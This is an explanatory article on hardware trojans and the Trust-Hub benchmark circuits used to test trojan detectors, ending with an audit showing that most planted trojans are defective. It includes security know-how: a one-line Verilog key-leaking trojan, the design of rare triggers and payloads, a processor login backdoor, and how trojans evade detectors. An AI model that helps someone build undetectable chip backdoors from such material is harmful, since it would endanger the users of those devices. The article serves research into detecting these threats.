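# Hardware trojan benchmarks and what they show about detectors of deliberate design flaws

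## What hardware trojans are and why researchers plant them

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden, malicious change to an electronic circuit, most often a chip. It may leak a secret key, give an intruder control of a processor, corrupt data or stop a device from working. Intent is part of the definition. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) treats an unintended modification as equivalent to a random fault. Unlike malicious software, a trojan sits beneath every program on the machine, including security software, and no update can remove it once a factory has made the circuit.

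Sandia National Laboratories' *A Survey on the Design, Detection, and Prevention of Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojans* (2025) recounts about two decades of research on designing, detecting and preventing trojans. Researchers have almost no real specimens, and no confirmed attack in public research to learn from, so they test their detectors on circuits in which they have planted trojans themselves, mainly those in a public collection called the Trust-Hub suite. The value of a good score on these circuits depends on how closely the planted trojans resemble the ones a real attacker would build.

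### From specification to silicon

A chip starts as a specification, which sets out what the chip must do and how much power, area and time it may use. Engineers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, written in a hardware language such as Verilog or VHDL. The code describes how values move between small storage elements, called registers, at each tick of the chip's clock. Most companies write only part of this code and connect it to ready-made blocks, called IP (intellectual property) cores, that they buy from outside vendors. A synthesis tool then translates the RTL code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires, or nets, between them, and removes any logic that has no effect. Other software places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every transistor and connection. A chip factory, called a foundry, makes the chip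 from the layout.

Some companies do synthesis and layout themselves, while others pay an external design house. Sisejkovic and colleagues note that the design house will usually also add wiring and registers for testing the finished chip. Several firms in several countries may have handled a design before anyone switches the chip on, and each could have changed it.

An attacker's earliest chances to insert a trojan come with the RTL code. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, lists three possible attackers at this stage: a vendor who sells a block with the trojan already inside, an insider at the company that designs the chip, and an outsider who breaks into that company's systems and alters the files. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, which classifies trojans by where and how an attacker inserts them, includes attacks through design tools and the scripts that drive them. A corrupted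 synthesis tool could add gates to the netlist that do not appear in the RTL code, so reviewing the code would not reveal them.

An attacker can also insert a trojan after the design is finished. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) consider a dishonest foundry, a single employee with access to its files, and someone who intercepts the layout on its way there and changes it. Layouts consist largely of standard cells, which are ready-drawn gates from a library. To show how small the change can be, the researchers looked for pairs of cells that do different things but look alike in electron-microscope images taken from the back of the chip. They found such pairs in all four manufacturing technologies they examined. In most pairs, one cell computed the logical inverse of the other. They then swapped cells of this kind in the design of Ibex,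 a small processor, to create a backdoor that gives a program privileges it should not have. They acknowledge that better or more expensive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs.

There is a good argument that an attacker would prefer to insert a trojan early, during design, though this is a matter of judgment. Matthew Hicks, a researcher quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, thinks it is much easier to put a trojan into a purchased block or into hardware code than to add one at the foundry, because design work resembles software. An attacker who has only the layout must first reconstruct what each part does, which can be read directly from the RTL code. Sisejkovic and colleagues point out that an attacker can skip the reconstruction, for instance by adding a gate that sometimes inverts a randomly chosen wire, but then cannot control the damage and may never see the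 trojan have any effect.

### Trigger and payload

Most trojans have two parts. The trigger waits for a rare condition, and the payload does the harm once that condition occurs. Take a block that encrypts data: it receives a 128-bit input, combines it with a secret 128-bit key and puts out the encrypted result. One altered line of Verilog is enough to make it leak the key:

`assign out = (in == MAGIC) ? key : ciphertext;`

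The comparison `in == MAGIC` is the trigger. It is true for exactly one input, a number the attacker has chosen. The rest of the line is the payload, a switch that outputs the key when the comparison is true and the correctly encrypted result otherwise. The attacker submits the chosen number and reads the key from the output. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so an engineer who tried a billion random inputs every second for a year would have roughly a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of triggering the trojan.

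Trojans in the research literature are often more elaborate. The trigger of AES-T800, a Trust-Hub circuit built around the common encryption standard AES, fires after four particular 128-bit inputs arrive in a fixed order. The payload is meant to leak the key through a covert channel, so that the normal output stays correct. In *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance*, Hallman, Landoll and colleagues describe triggers that fire at a set time, triggers that fire after an event has happened a set number of times, and triggers that attackers split into several smaller ones, which must all be active at once. They also list trojans with no trigger, which are on from the start. A useful trigger has to be unlikely to fire in normal operation yet easy for the attacker to set off, or at least certain to fire at a time the attacker can predict.

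A hardware trojan doesn't need much circuitry. In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues modified the code of Leon3, an open-source processor, and ran the result on a development board with a full Linux system. In one attack, the attacker sends the machine an unrequested network packet. The operating system has to inspect the packet before discarding it, and during this inspection the trigger detects a sequence of bytes inside. The processor then loads the rest of the packet as firmware that ordinary programs cannot see. This firmware monitors the login program and accepts the password "letmein" for any account, including the administrator's. After one successful login it removes itself. The backdoor needed 1,341 additional gates, and the mechanism behind it enlarged the processor's logic by 0.08 percent.

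### Why ordinary testing misses them

Chip companies test their designs heavily because mistakes in silicon are expensive. The engineers who do this testing, called verification, base their tests on the specification. They check that the encryption block encrypts and does so on time. The block in the example above passes every such test unless somebody happens to try the one bad input. Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware Trojans and the Problem of Trust in Integrated Circuits* says verification shows that hardware does what it is supposed to do but gives little confidence that it does nothing else.

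Accidental bugs are easier to look for than trojans. According to *Hardware Trojans* (2021), a set of university lecture slides, the specification limits the bugs that engineers have to look for, but nothing limits the unwanted functions that an attacker might add. Some trojans break the specification, even if only for one input in 10<sup>38</sup>, while others break none of its requirements. For example, a trojan may leak the key through tiny variations in power consumption, which the specification probably never mentions, or may change the circuit's behavior only in situations that the specification leaves open.

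Trojans are much easier to find when engineers have a trusted reference, a version of the design they know to be clean. Software can then prove mathematically that two designs behave identically for all inputs, without trying each one, and the altered line in the encryption block would fail this check. But a trusted reference seldom exists. Hallman and colleagues name open RISC-V processor cores as one exception and say that writing such a model for other blocks may cost too much. A company that buys a block normally has only the vendor's version. The buyer of a finished, off-the-shelf chip is in a worse position. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) observe in *COVERT* that this buyer has to treat the firms that designed and made the chip as untrusted, can see only its inputs and outputs, and has nothing clean to compare it with.

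Engineers who build a purchased block into a chip know little about how it works, and thoroughly reviewing every block's code line by line would cost more than companies will pay. Detectors therefore rely on indirect signs, such as logic that almost never becomes active or code that resembles known trojans. Each sign is based on a guess about what attackers do, and the natural way to test those guesses would be with a collection of real trojans.

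### What is publicly known about real attacks

No collection of hardware trojans from real attacks exists. Krieg wrote in 2023 that nobody had reported a real incident, and Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote that year that they knew of no confirmed case. This still appears to be true in late 2026. After a Syrian radar system failed to warn of an airstrike, commentators speculated that trojans in its chips were responsible. In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that a tiny chip had been added in the factory to server boards made by Supermicro, but security agencies in Europe and America said they could find no evidence of this, according to New Electronics' *Trust no-one*. Even if true, the Bloomberg story concerns an extra part on a circuit board, not a change to a chip's design.

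Tampering with devices on their way to the customer does happen. King and colleagues note that Russian agents modified typewriters bound for the American embassy in Moscow, and that Apple shipped iPods carrying a computer virus in 2006. In the most damaging recent case, Ledger, which makes wallets, small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency, announced in October 2026 that thieves had used a hardware backdoor to take about $102 million from its customers. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) traces the devices to an authorized reseller in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed* reports that the thieves had added parts to finished wallets, including modules for a mobile-phone connection.

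Tampered wallets from Ledger's competitor Trezor come slightly closer to a trojan in the strict sense. In *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* (2026), Zetter describes two that the hardware specialist Joe Grand had examined. Attackers had replaced the microcontroller, the small processor that runs the wallet, with one carrying their own code. A genuine wallet generates a random recovery phrase, and anyone who has the phrase can rebuild the owner's keys. The altered wallets picked from a dozen or so phrases that the attackers already knew. Here too, though, the malicious part was the program that the chip ran, not the design of its circuits.

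The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there are none, because the reliability of the tools that would have to find them is in doubt. Such trojans may be rare, since altering a chip design takes skill and money, and an attacker who can get the same result by opening a box and soldering has little reason to bother. But a company that found a trojan in its products might well keep quiet to protect its business, as Sisejkovic and colleagues suggest. Trojans are also harder to notice than the wallet implants, which came to light after money disappeared. Anyone who opened a Ledger wallet could see the added part. A few hundred extra gates among millions leave no such trace, and a trojan that only copies a key may never cause a loss that its victim can connect to the chip.

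### The logic of planting flaws

Researchers plant trojans to make up for the lack of real cases. A researcher inserts a trojan into an ordinary design, called the host circuit, then runs the detector and checks whether it flags the right place. Because the researcher knows where every trojan is, they can count the misses, which is impossible with a chip of unknown history. Researchers count false alarms by running the detector on unmodified designs, called clean circuits.

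Papers on trojan detection commonly report three scores. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of planted trojans, or of their gates, that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean circuits or gates that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and it falls as trojans become rarer even if the detector stays the same.

If a detector finds 74 of 100 planted trojans, 74 percent is a fair estimate of the share of real trojans it would find only if planted and real trojans are alike in the ways that affect detection. Which similarities matter depends on how the detector works. A detector that searches for signals that almost never change is strongly affected by the rarity of the trigger but not by names in the source code. Those names may be the most important factor if the detector has learned from the text of the code.

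A little arithmetic shows how far the estimate can go wrong. Sort trojans into kinds, write *d<sub>k</sub>* for the detector's success rate on kind *k*, and write *w<sub>k</sub>* for the share of all trojans that belong to that kind. The overall detection rate is then the weighted sum

*D* = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>* *d<sub>k</sub>*.

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of trojans that wait for a special input and 10 percent of those that count ordinary events. On a test suite with 80 percent special-input trojans and 20 percent counters, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the proportions are reversed in real attacks, it catches 26 percent. Adding a thousand more trojans to the suite in the same mix would only make the 74 percent figure more precise. Experiments can measure the detection rate *d<sub>k</sub>* for each kind of trojan that researchers have thought of. Nobody knows the share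 *w<sub>k</sub>* of each kind in real attacks, and an attacker who has read the published results can choose the kind with the lowest *d<sub>k</sub>*.

Hallman and colleagues tested a commercial tool that scans RTL code for suspicious patterns without a trusted reference. Several of them worked for OneSpin, the company that made it. The tool detected the trojans in the four groups of Trust-Hub circuits for which they list results. Engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organization, also wrote nine trojans and inserted them into three designs typical of military and space equipment. The tool found one of the nine. The cause of this gap is uncertain, because the host circuits differed as well as the trojans, and nine is a small number. But most of the triggers in the trojans that the tool missed across the whole study counted basic control events, with code that looks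 like the counters in legitimate designs.

Krieg argues that because the field depends on assumptions, researchers must be able to verify that those assumptions hold in realistic settings. This is hard for two practical reasons. First, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) point out in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that modern chips contain hundreds of thousands to millions of nets, while the public test circuits are far smaller and made by hand. Second, making a published trojan more realistic also makes it more useful to somebody who wants to build one.

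## How the Trust-Hub circuits were made

Before Trust-Hub, researchers usually tested their detectors on trojans they had written themselves. Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) explain in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* why this made results hard to compare. One detector may catch a trojan that another misses. Research groups also assumed different circuit sizes and amounts of variation between chips, and they reported different metrics. Often nobody had checked that the trojans would get past a factory's routine tests, as a real trojan must.

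The first grant for a shared collection of circuits came in 2010, when the US National Science Foundation gave the University of Connecticut $40,000 for a planning project, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. One graduate and one undergraduate student worked on a preliminary set of circuits and a website. *Research initiative to enhance integrity of integrated circuits* (2011) announced a grant of $1.2 million for four universities. Mohammad Tehranipoor of Connecticut led the project with Farinaz Koushanfar of Rice University, Ramesh Karri of the Polytechnic Institute of New York University and Miodrag Potkonjak of UCLA. They wanted to give researchers common test circuits of known difficulty. The project had produced more than 100 circuits with trojans by early 2015, according to the final report, also on Grantome.

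### Finding places to hide a trojan

Salmani, Tehranipoor and Karri set out the method for netlists in *On design vulnerability analysis and trust benchmarks development* (2013), and Shakya and colleagues extended it to RTL code and layouts. The method is based on what an attacker would want, which is a trojan that stays off during tests, uses almost no extra power and causes no noticeable delay. Software searches the host circuit in three steps for nets where a trojan could meet these conditions.

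The power analysis estimates how often each net switches between 0 and 1. It assumes that every input and register output has a 50% chance of being 1, then calculates forward through the gates. For example, an AND gate with eight such inputs outputs 1 only once in 256 times, so its output rarely changes. Nets that switch less often than a chosen threshold become candidates for the trigger's inputs.

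The delay analysis deals with the capacitance that a trojan adds to any net it connects to. The net then needs more charge to change its value, so it changes more slowly. Engineers might notice this delay on the slowest path through the circuit, which limits the clock speed, so the software favors nets on faster paths. It also avoids taking several nets from one path, where the delays would add up. The structural analysis then looks for nets that standard factory tests cannot check, for example because redundant logic masks them.

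Shakya and colleagues applied this method to an Ethernet controller with 102,669 nets. Of these, 23,783 had a switching probability below 0.1, and only 99 had one below 0.0001. The circuit had no untestable nets. They identified 494 nets, about half a percent of the total, as good places to connect a trigger.

A separate program can then build triggers by feeding random inputs to the host, listing the nets that almost never take a certain value, and picking a few of them at random as inputs to a new trigger. A commercial test tool checks that some input sets the trigger off. The researchers chose the payloads and inserted the trojans by hand. Despite these precautions, Krieg could not fire most of the netlist triggers he tried in a later audit, and he judged only three of 83 trojans in the suite effective.

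RTL code has no gates to analyze, so Shakya and colleagues rate its statements. The hardness of a statement is the number of values a control signal can take, divided by the number for which the statement runs. In the encryption block described earlier, the comparison `in == MAGIC` is true for one value out of 2<sup>128</sup>, so the statement that leaks the key has a hardness of 2<sup>128</sup>. Observability, a second measure, is how easily a signal reaches an output. In b01, a small public test circuit, the highest hardness was 64. The larger b05 is a better place to hide a trojan because its highest hardness was about 440,000, with an observability of zero.

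For layouts, the software looks for empty space on the chip and unused room for wiring above it, because a dishonest foundry would need both to insert a trojan. The gaps in the layout of another test circuit, b15, averaged about 41 times the area of its smallest gate, which is ample room for a trojan of a few gates. The best gaps are also near nets that rarely switch.

Detectors that search for rarely active logic have an advantage on the Trust-Hub circuits, because the builders used low activity to choose where to place many of the trojans.

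### How rare a trigger is

A trigger becomes rare by requiring several uncommon values at once. Take four nets, each of which is 1 with probability 0.05 when the circuit receives a random input, and connect them to an AND gate. The trigger fires when all four are 1. If the nets are independent, the probability of this is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625,

or about once in 160,000 random inputs. An engineer who tried 160,000 inputs would still have a 37 percent chance of never firing the trigger. With a fifth net of the same kind, it would fire about once in 3.2 million inputs.

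Many triggers in the suite are rarer than this. Shakya and colleagues give a probability of 1.59 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or one in 6.3 million, for RS232-T1700, a trojan in a serial-port circuit. For EthernetMAC10GE-T710, whose trigger compares 16 bits with a fixed pattern, they give 6.4 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. That is roughly the chance that 16 independent nets would all match the pattern if each had the required value about 4 percent of the time.

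Real nets are not independent, though, because they share inputs and gates further back in the circuit. If the four nets in the example all carry copies of one signal, the trigger fires on 5 percent of inputs. If one of the nets can be 1 only when another is 0, the trigger never fires. The individual probabilities of 0.05 therefore show only that the trigger's probability is between 0 and 0.05.

Both kinds of dependence can occur in the suite. *A Computer Scientist's Evaluation of Publically Available Hardware Trojan Benchmarks* (Slayback, 2015) traced the triggers of the serial-port netlists back gate by gate and found that the branches of a trigger commonly share source gates. In RS232-T1400, the branches' conditions contradict each other, so no input can satisfy them all.

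The power analysis also assumes that each register holds a 1 half of the time, which can be wrong. A counter that cycles from 0 to 9 needs four registers, but the one for the highest bit holds a 1 only a fifth of the time, and six of the sixteen possible patterns never occur. A trigger that requires one of those six patterns can never fire, yet the analysis treats it as rare. Random inputs are also a poor model of normal use, in which some values occur constantly and others never do.

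### The detectability score

Even a trojan that never fires has physical effects. Its gates switch as the nets they watch change, which uses power, and its wires slow down the signals they touch. Engineers can try to measure such side effects, called side channels, on a finished chip. Shakya and colleagues combine the two into a score for netlist trojans, which they call detectability:

*T* = √(*P*<sup>2</sup> + *Q*<sup>2</sup>), where

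*P* = (*A*<sub>trojan</sub> / *S*<sub>trojan</sub>) / (*A*<sub>host</sub> / *S*<sub>host</sub>) and *Q* = *C*<sub>added</sub> / *C*<sub>path</sub>.

*A* is the number of times nets switch while the circuit processes a set of random inputs, and *S* is the size in cells. *P* is therefore the switching per cell inside the trojan, relative to that in the clean host. *C*<sub>added</sub> is the capacitance the trojan adds. *C*<sub>path</sub> is the original capacitance of the path the trojan affects, or of the largest such path if there are several. A higher *T* means the trojan is easier to detect.

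The researchers put the same 12-cell trojan, a comparator that watches 16 nets, at four places in the Ethernet controller. The clean controller has 102,047 cells, and its nets switched 106,664,486 times in the test, or about 1,045 times per cell. At the most exposed place the trojan's nets switched 13,484 times, or about 1,124 times per cell, so *P* = 1,124 / 1,045 ≈ 1.075. The trojan added 0.00493 picofarads to a path of 0.05260, so *Q* ≈ 0.094. The score is

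*T* = √(1.075<sup>2</sup> + 0.094<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 1.079.

The same twelve cells scored 0.304 at the best-hidden location. Location alone changed the score by a factor of more than three, which supports the builders' decision to choose locations carefully.

The score is more useful for ranking trojans than for predicting whether anyone will find them. *P* is an average per cell, so it doesn't reflect the trojan's size relative to its host. The trojan that scored 1.079 produced only about 0.013 percent as much switching as the whole controller. Someone measuring the power consumption of a real chip would have to separate that from noise and from the normal differences between chips. The score also has no term for clues in the source code, so it doesn't indicate how well a detector that reads RTL code will do.

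Most of the scores that Shakya and colleagues list for the smaller circuits match the plain sum *P* + *Q*, not the square root in their formula. They give 0.411 for s38417-T200, for example, where the formula yields about 0.294. Anyone who uses the scores to compare trojans should recalculate them first. The large differences would remain. In one host, s38584, the published scores range from 0.014 for a trojan whose nets never switched to 2.85 for one with 731 cells and a lot of added wiring.

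### What the collection contains

Trust-Hub's taxonomy sorts trojans in six ways. The counts below come from Shakya and colleagues, who list some circuits under more than one heading.

| Category | What it describes | Circuits in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | When the attacker makes the change | Design 80, fabrication 8 |
| Abstraction level | Which form of the design the attacker changes | RTL 51, netlist 25, layout 12 |
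| Activation | What switches the trojan on | Triggered 79, always on 11 |
| Effect | What harm it does | Changed function 35, denial of service 34, leaked information 24, reduced performance 3 |
| Location | Which part of the device it affects | Processor 51, input and output 4, power supply 2, clock 2 |
| Physical characteristics | What the change looks like physically | Type 86, structure 8, distribution 2 |

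The taxonomy has categories for trojans in memory and for attacks during specification, testing and packaging, but the 2017 list of circuits has no examples of these.

A circuit's name consists of its host, the letter T and a number. The last digit of the number is the version, the digit before it is the placement, and the rest identifies the trojan. AES-T800 is trojan 8 in the AES host, at placement 0 and in version 0, and s38584-T200 is trojan 2 in the host s38584. Numbering restarts for each host, so trojan 2 in one host may be unrelated to trojan 2 in another. Some papers, such as *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026), write s38584-T200 as s38584t200.

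The hosts include the encryption circuits AES and BasicRSA, two small microcontrollers, the serial port RS232, the Ethernet controller, and circuits that connect or control memory and displays. Others, such as s38584 and b19, come from older public collections for research on chip testing. Most hosts are small. In the 30 netlists that *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) examines, the serial ports have 215 to 273 gates, the other circuits have 2,115 to 7,204, and each infected circuit has 2 to 46 trojan gates.

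*A Benchmark Suite of RT-level Hardware Trojans for Pipelined Microprocessor Cores* (Damljanovic, Ruospo and colleagues, 2021) calls such hosts obsolete. The only processors among the RTL hosts were small microcontrollers, and none was pipelined. A pipelined processor, like those in modern cars, works on several instructions at once. Damljanovic and colleagues therefore wrote 28 trojans for an open-source pipelined processor. Shakya and colleagues had themselves warned that some detectors might become unusable on circuits of industrial size.

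Trojans within a host family often share parts. AES-T700 and AES-T800 both leak key bits by combining them with a pseudorandom sequence, but AES-T700 is triggered by a single input and AES-T800 by a sequence of inputs. According to Slayback, AES-T1000 combines features of AES-T200 and AES-T700. Two dozen AES files therefore contain far fewer than two dozen separate ideas, and a detector that finds one trojan has a good chance of finding others that share its parts.

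A typical download contains the design with the trojan, a description of the trojan and often a clean version of the host. Most also include a testbench, a program that sets off the trigger by feeding inputs to the circuit in simulation. The documentation gives the trojan's exact location so that researchers can score their detectors. Shakya and colleagues warn researchers to consult this documentation only after the detector has run.

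The layout circuits are the least useful part of the collection. Several contain no added gates. In EthernetMAC10GE-T100 one wire is too wide and disturbs its neighbors, and in EthernetMAC10GE-T400 some power lines are too narrow. Krieg notes that these circuits have no clean versions for comparison, and he knew of no study that had used them. Published detection rates on Trust-Hub therefore come almost entirely from the RTL and netlist circuits.

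### Why the counts differ

Slayback counted 92 trojans on the site in 2015. Shakya and colleagues gave a total of 91 in 2017, although the entries in their breakdown by abstraction level add up to 88. Other papers give 96. That figure may come from the 2017 breakdown by effect, whose four entries add up to 96 when trojans with two effects are counted twice.

In 2023, Krieg counted 106 circuits in 17 design classes, made up of 59 RTL circuits, 39 netlists and 8 layouts. Most of the increase over earlier counts seems to come from new circuits. In 2021, Damljanovic and colleagues found 52 RTL circuits, including 21 for AES and 10 for RS232. Krieg lists 27 for AES and 14 for RS232, ten more in total. He also counts the b19 circuits as netlists, while Damljanovic and colleagues count three of them as RTL. The ten additional circuits minus these three account exactly for the difference between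 52 and 59. Krieg's total includes two entries for TRIT, a set of software-generated circuits.

The 30 netlists in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* come from only 19 Trust-Hub downloads, because each of the 11 serial-port downloads contains versions for two manufacturing processes. A paper that reports results on "30 Trust-Hub circuits" may therefore have tested only 19 trojans.

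The site has since expanded beyond its original purpose. In *Enhancement of Trust-Hub, a Web-based Portal to support the Cybersecurity Research Community*, Tehranipoor, Forte and colleagues (2023) report more than 400 benchmarks of all kinds, 14 software tools and 14 datasets. These include circuits for testing defenses against design theft and images for spotting counterfeit parts, so 400 is not the number of trojans. Visitors downloaded 36 items a day between July 2020 and March 2023, and trojan circuits were among the most popular. The site also offers a program that inserts trojans automatically, described in *An Automated Configurable Trojan Insertion Framework for Dynamic Trust Benchmarks*.

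### How simple the trojans are

The taxonomy does not describe how well a trojan hides once its trigger has fired. Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2016), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design*, proposed several measures of this, three of which they worked out for Trust-Hub:

- *d* is the number of wires that carry the signal from the trigger to the payload. A trigger may watch sixteen nets and still have *d* = 1 if its result travels on one wire.
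- *t* is the largest number of clock ticks between that signal and its effect at the circuit's output.
- *α* is the probability that the output looks normal even though the trojan has fired.

BasicRSA-T100 is a simple circuit that, as Slayback describes it, compares its input with the hexadecimal number 44444444. If they match, it outputs the exponent instead of the correct result. When the circuit is decrypting, the exponent is the secret key. One wire carries the result of the comparison, so *d* = 1. The wrong output appears without delay, so *t* = 0. The 32-bit exponent could equal the correct result only by coincidence, so *α* = 1/2<sup>32</sup>. Anyone who checks the output when this trojan fires will almost certainly see that it is wrong.

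s38417-T200 is at the other extreme, with *d* = 1, *t* = 5 and *α* of about 0.99. Its trigger could fire during a test without anyone noticing. But Haider and colleagues observe that a very high *α* also has a drawback for the attacker, since a trojan that almost never changes the output does little harm. Their values of *α* are rough upper limits. They multiply the chances that each gate between the trigger and the output will pass on a 1, and take this chance to be one half for an XOR gate. But a change at one input of an XOR gate always changes its output if the other input stays the same, so the method can make a trojan look stealthier than it is.

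The classification leaves out trojans that leak information through side channels, including AES-T800, and those in the microcontrollers, whose exact output is harder to predict. Every Trust-Hub trojan that Haider and colleagues classified has *d* = 1. To show what this leaves untested, they designed a trojan with *d* = 2. A small counter drives two wires that normally carry the same value, and the payload leaks a secret when they differ. Because each wire switches often, a test for single wires stuck at 0 or 1 would miss this trojan unless the test ran long enough to trigger it.

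## Whether the planted trojans work

Most of the trojans in the Trust-Hub suite have undocumented defects. Krieg reported this in autumn 2023 at ICCAD, a peer-reviewed conference on chip-design software, after auditing most of the suite with his students' help. By his criteria, only three of the trojans are usable as they stand. The defects can skew published detection rates, because some make a trojan easier to find and others make it impossible to find.

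### Four requirements

The audit starts from Krieg's threat model, which describes the attack that a benchmark should represent. In this attack, a vendor, an insider or an intruder has altered a purchased block. The altered block must be a drop-in replacement for the genuine one, so an engineer following the vendor's data sheet can build it into a chip without connecting extra wires. The attacker is a skilled chip designer who expects the victim to review the code and who can trigger the trojan at will.

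From this model he derives four properties:

- Correctness means that the host still meets its specification and that the trojan does what the attacker intended. The code must also follow good design practice, so that design tools don't issue warnings about it.
- Maliciousness means that the trojan harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its data, and that the attacker has a way to activate it.
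- Stealthiness means that the trojan adds no visible files, modules or connections, imitates the style of the original code down to its indentation, and is very unlikely to go off by accident.
- Persistence means that the malicious logic survives synthesis.

A benchmark is effective, *E*, only if it has all four:

*E* = *C* ∧ *M* ∧ *S* ∧ *P*,

where ∧ stands for "and". A trojan that fails on one property therefore gets the same verdict as a trojan that fails on all of them.

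For each benchmark, the reviewers read the documentation of the clean and infected designs, then compared their files and their outermost modules, including all inputs and outputs. They simulated the infected design before and after synthesis and checked its behavior against both specifications. Finally, they read the code for anything unusual. A trojan passed the persistence test if it survived synthesis into generic logic. This test was lenient, because a later step, which fits the design to a particular factory's cells, could still remove the trojan.

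### AES-T800 under review

Krieg's worked example is AES-T800, the trojan that activates after a sequence of four inputs. Its documented purpose is to leak the secret key, so it counts as malicious.

The design files are enough to show that the circuit isn't stealthy. The clean design has six files and the infected one has ten, including one named Trojan_Trigger.v. The infected design also has a new outermost module, with an extra input for a reset signal and an extra output named Capacitance. A customer who followed the data sheet would connect the original encryption module and leave the trojan out of the chip.

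The trigger worked in a simulation of the RTL code, where its signal changed from 0 to 1 after the testbench supplied the last of the four inputs. Krieg then synthesized the code and simulated the resulting netlist with the same testbench. This time the signal changed to 1 as soon as the reset ended, without the four inputs.

The problem lies in how the trigger's code records its progress through the sequence. It uses four one-bit variables, one for each expected input. Designers normally keep such values in flip-flops, which change only at a tick of the clock, but this code does not refer to the clock. It specifies when each variable becomes 0 or 1 and leaves out every other case. In those cases the variable must keep its old value, and under the Verilog standard a synthesis tool has to build a latch to hold it. A latch copies its input while a control signal is on and holds the last value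 after the signal goes off.

Krieg attributes the failure to the unpredictability of latches and does not trace it further. The likely cause is a race between two signals. During the reset, each latch is open and its input is 0. When the reset ends, the latch should close, but its input also changes to 1, the value it would store if the right data arrived. If the input changes slightly before the latch closes, the latch stores the 1. Once all four latches store a 1, the trigger is on. In a real chip the outcome would depend on tiny differences in delay, so the trojan might behave differently between chips.

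The trojan also fails on correctness and persistence because its waiting behavior disappears in synthesis. Engineers routinely search for latches, which often come from coding mistakes, so these four latches would attract attention even if the trigger worked. If the customer left the Capacitance output unconnected, nothing in the chip would depend on the trojan, and the synthesis tool could delete all of it.

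The payload is weak too. Slayback examined the circuit in 2015 and found that the payload combines the lowest eight bits of the key with eight bits from a pseudorandom generator and outputs the result continuously. The trigger only starts the generator. Until then, the key bits are combined with a constant, so anyone who knows the constant can recover them. An attacker with those eight bits would still have to guess the other 120, which leaves about 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> possible keys.

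### Three of 82

Krieg reports that three of 83 benchmarks met all four requirements. They are BasicRSA-T100, in an encryption circuit; memctrl-T100, in a memory controller; and wb_conmax-T300, in a circuit that connects the parts of a chip. He recommends memctrl-T100 in particular as a model for future benchmarks because its attack combines hardware with software.

The figure of 83 seems to be a slip. The paper's table of results has 82 rows, and its overview of the suite also leads to 82, because the audit leaves out 24 of the 106 circuits (8 layouts, 14 netlists that resemble others in the sample and 2 circuits generated by software). With 82 circuits, the share that passed is 3.7 percent instead of 3.6.

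That table also shows which requirement matters most. Many circuits fail on several properties, so the failures below add up to more than 82.

| Property | Circuits that fail on it | Circuits that would pass without this requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 74 | 33 |
| Stealthiness | 48 | 5 |
| Persistence | 36 | 3 |
| Maliciousness | 7 | 3 |

Thirty circuits fail on correctness alone. Twenty are netlists whose triggers Krieg could not fire or verify. Nine are serial ports in RTL code, where he found that the trojan works but the host circuit does not. The last is an MC8051 microcontroller with a trojan, whose files lack a memory that tools can synthesize.

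### What is wrong with the others

The audit lists nine causes of failure, and many circuits have more than one.

| Defect | Circuits |
|---|---|
| The trojan works in simulation but not after synthesis | Many of the AES circuits, all four PIC16F84 microcontrollers |
| No input seems to fire the trigger | Most netlists, including those with the hosts s35932, s38417, s38584 and vga_lcd |
| Synthesis removes the trojan because nothing uses its output | Many of the AES circuits |
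| The trojan adds files, modules or connections | All 28 AES circuits |
| The clean host is faulty or incomplete | All 14 RS232 circuits in RTL code, the MC8051 circuits |
| The payload does more than its documentation describes | RS232-T2100 to T2400 |
| The change has no apparent malicious purpose | AES-T2300 to T2800 |
| The trigger fires too easily | Most of AES-T2300 to T2800 |
| A trigger gate has the same signal on both inputs | Many netlists |

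Krieg used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to look for inputs that would activate the netlist triggers. In almost every case, it found none. He attributes this to the builders connecting triggers to the least active nets in the host without making sure that the required values could occur together.

Slayback traced the eleven serial-port netlists gate by gate and found that the triggers in RS232-T1000, T1100, T1400 and T1500 need one signal to be 0 and 1 at the same time. Six others need the counter for bits in the current byte to be at 13 or 14. A byte has eight bits, so in normal operation the counter should never get that far and these six trojans should never fire, although the documentation gives every serial-port netlist trojan a probability of firing. The remaining netlist, RS232-T1800, switches a few wires that nothing else in the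 circuit uses.

The six triggers might still fire during factory tests. The registers in these netlists have a test connection that lets engineers load values directly, including values the circuit would never reach by itself. A trojan that fires only during these tests would be useless to an attacker.

Some trojans could work in principle but are too slow to be practical. AES-T900 and five other AES circuits use a counter that fires after 2<sup>128</sup> − 1 encryptions, which would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion encryptions per second. AES-T600 and two other circuits share a payload that leaks the key one bit at a time but holds each bit for at least 2<sup>127</sup> clock cycles, so only the first bit would ever leak. A counter can still make a practical trigger, as in RS232-T300, which waits for 2<sup>32</sup> bytes. A serial port running at the common speed of 115,200 bits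 per second would send that many in a little over four days.

Other triggers go off too early. Slayback found that coding errors make AES-T400, T600 and T1600 fire at every reset, whatever the input.

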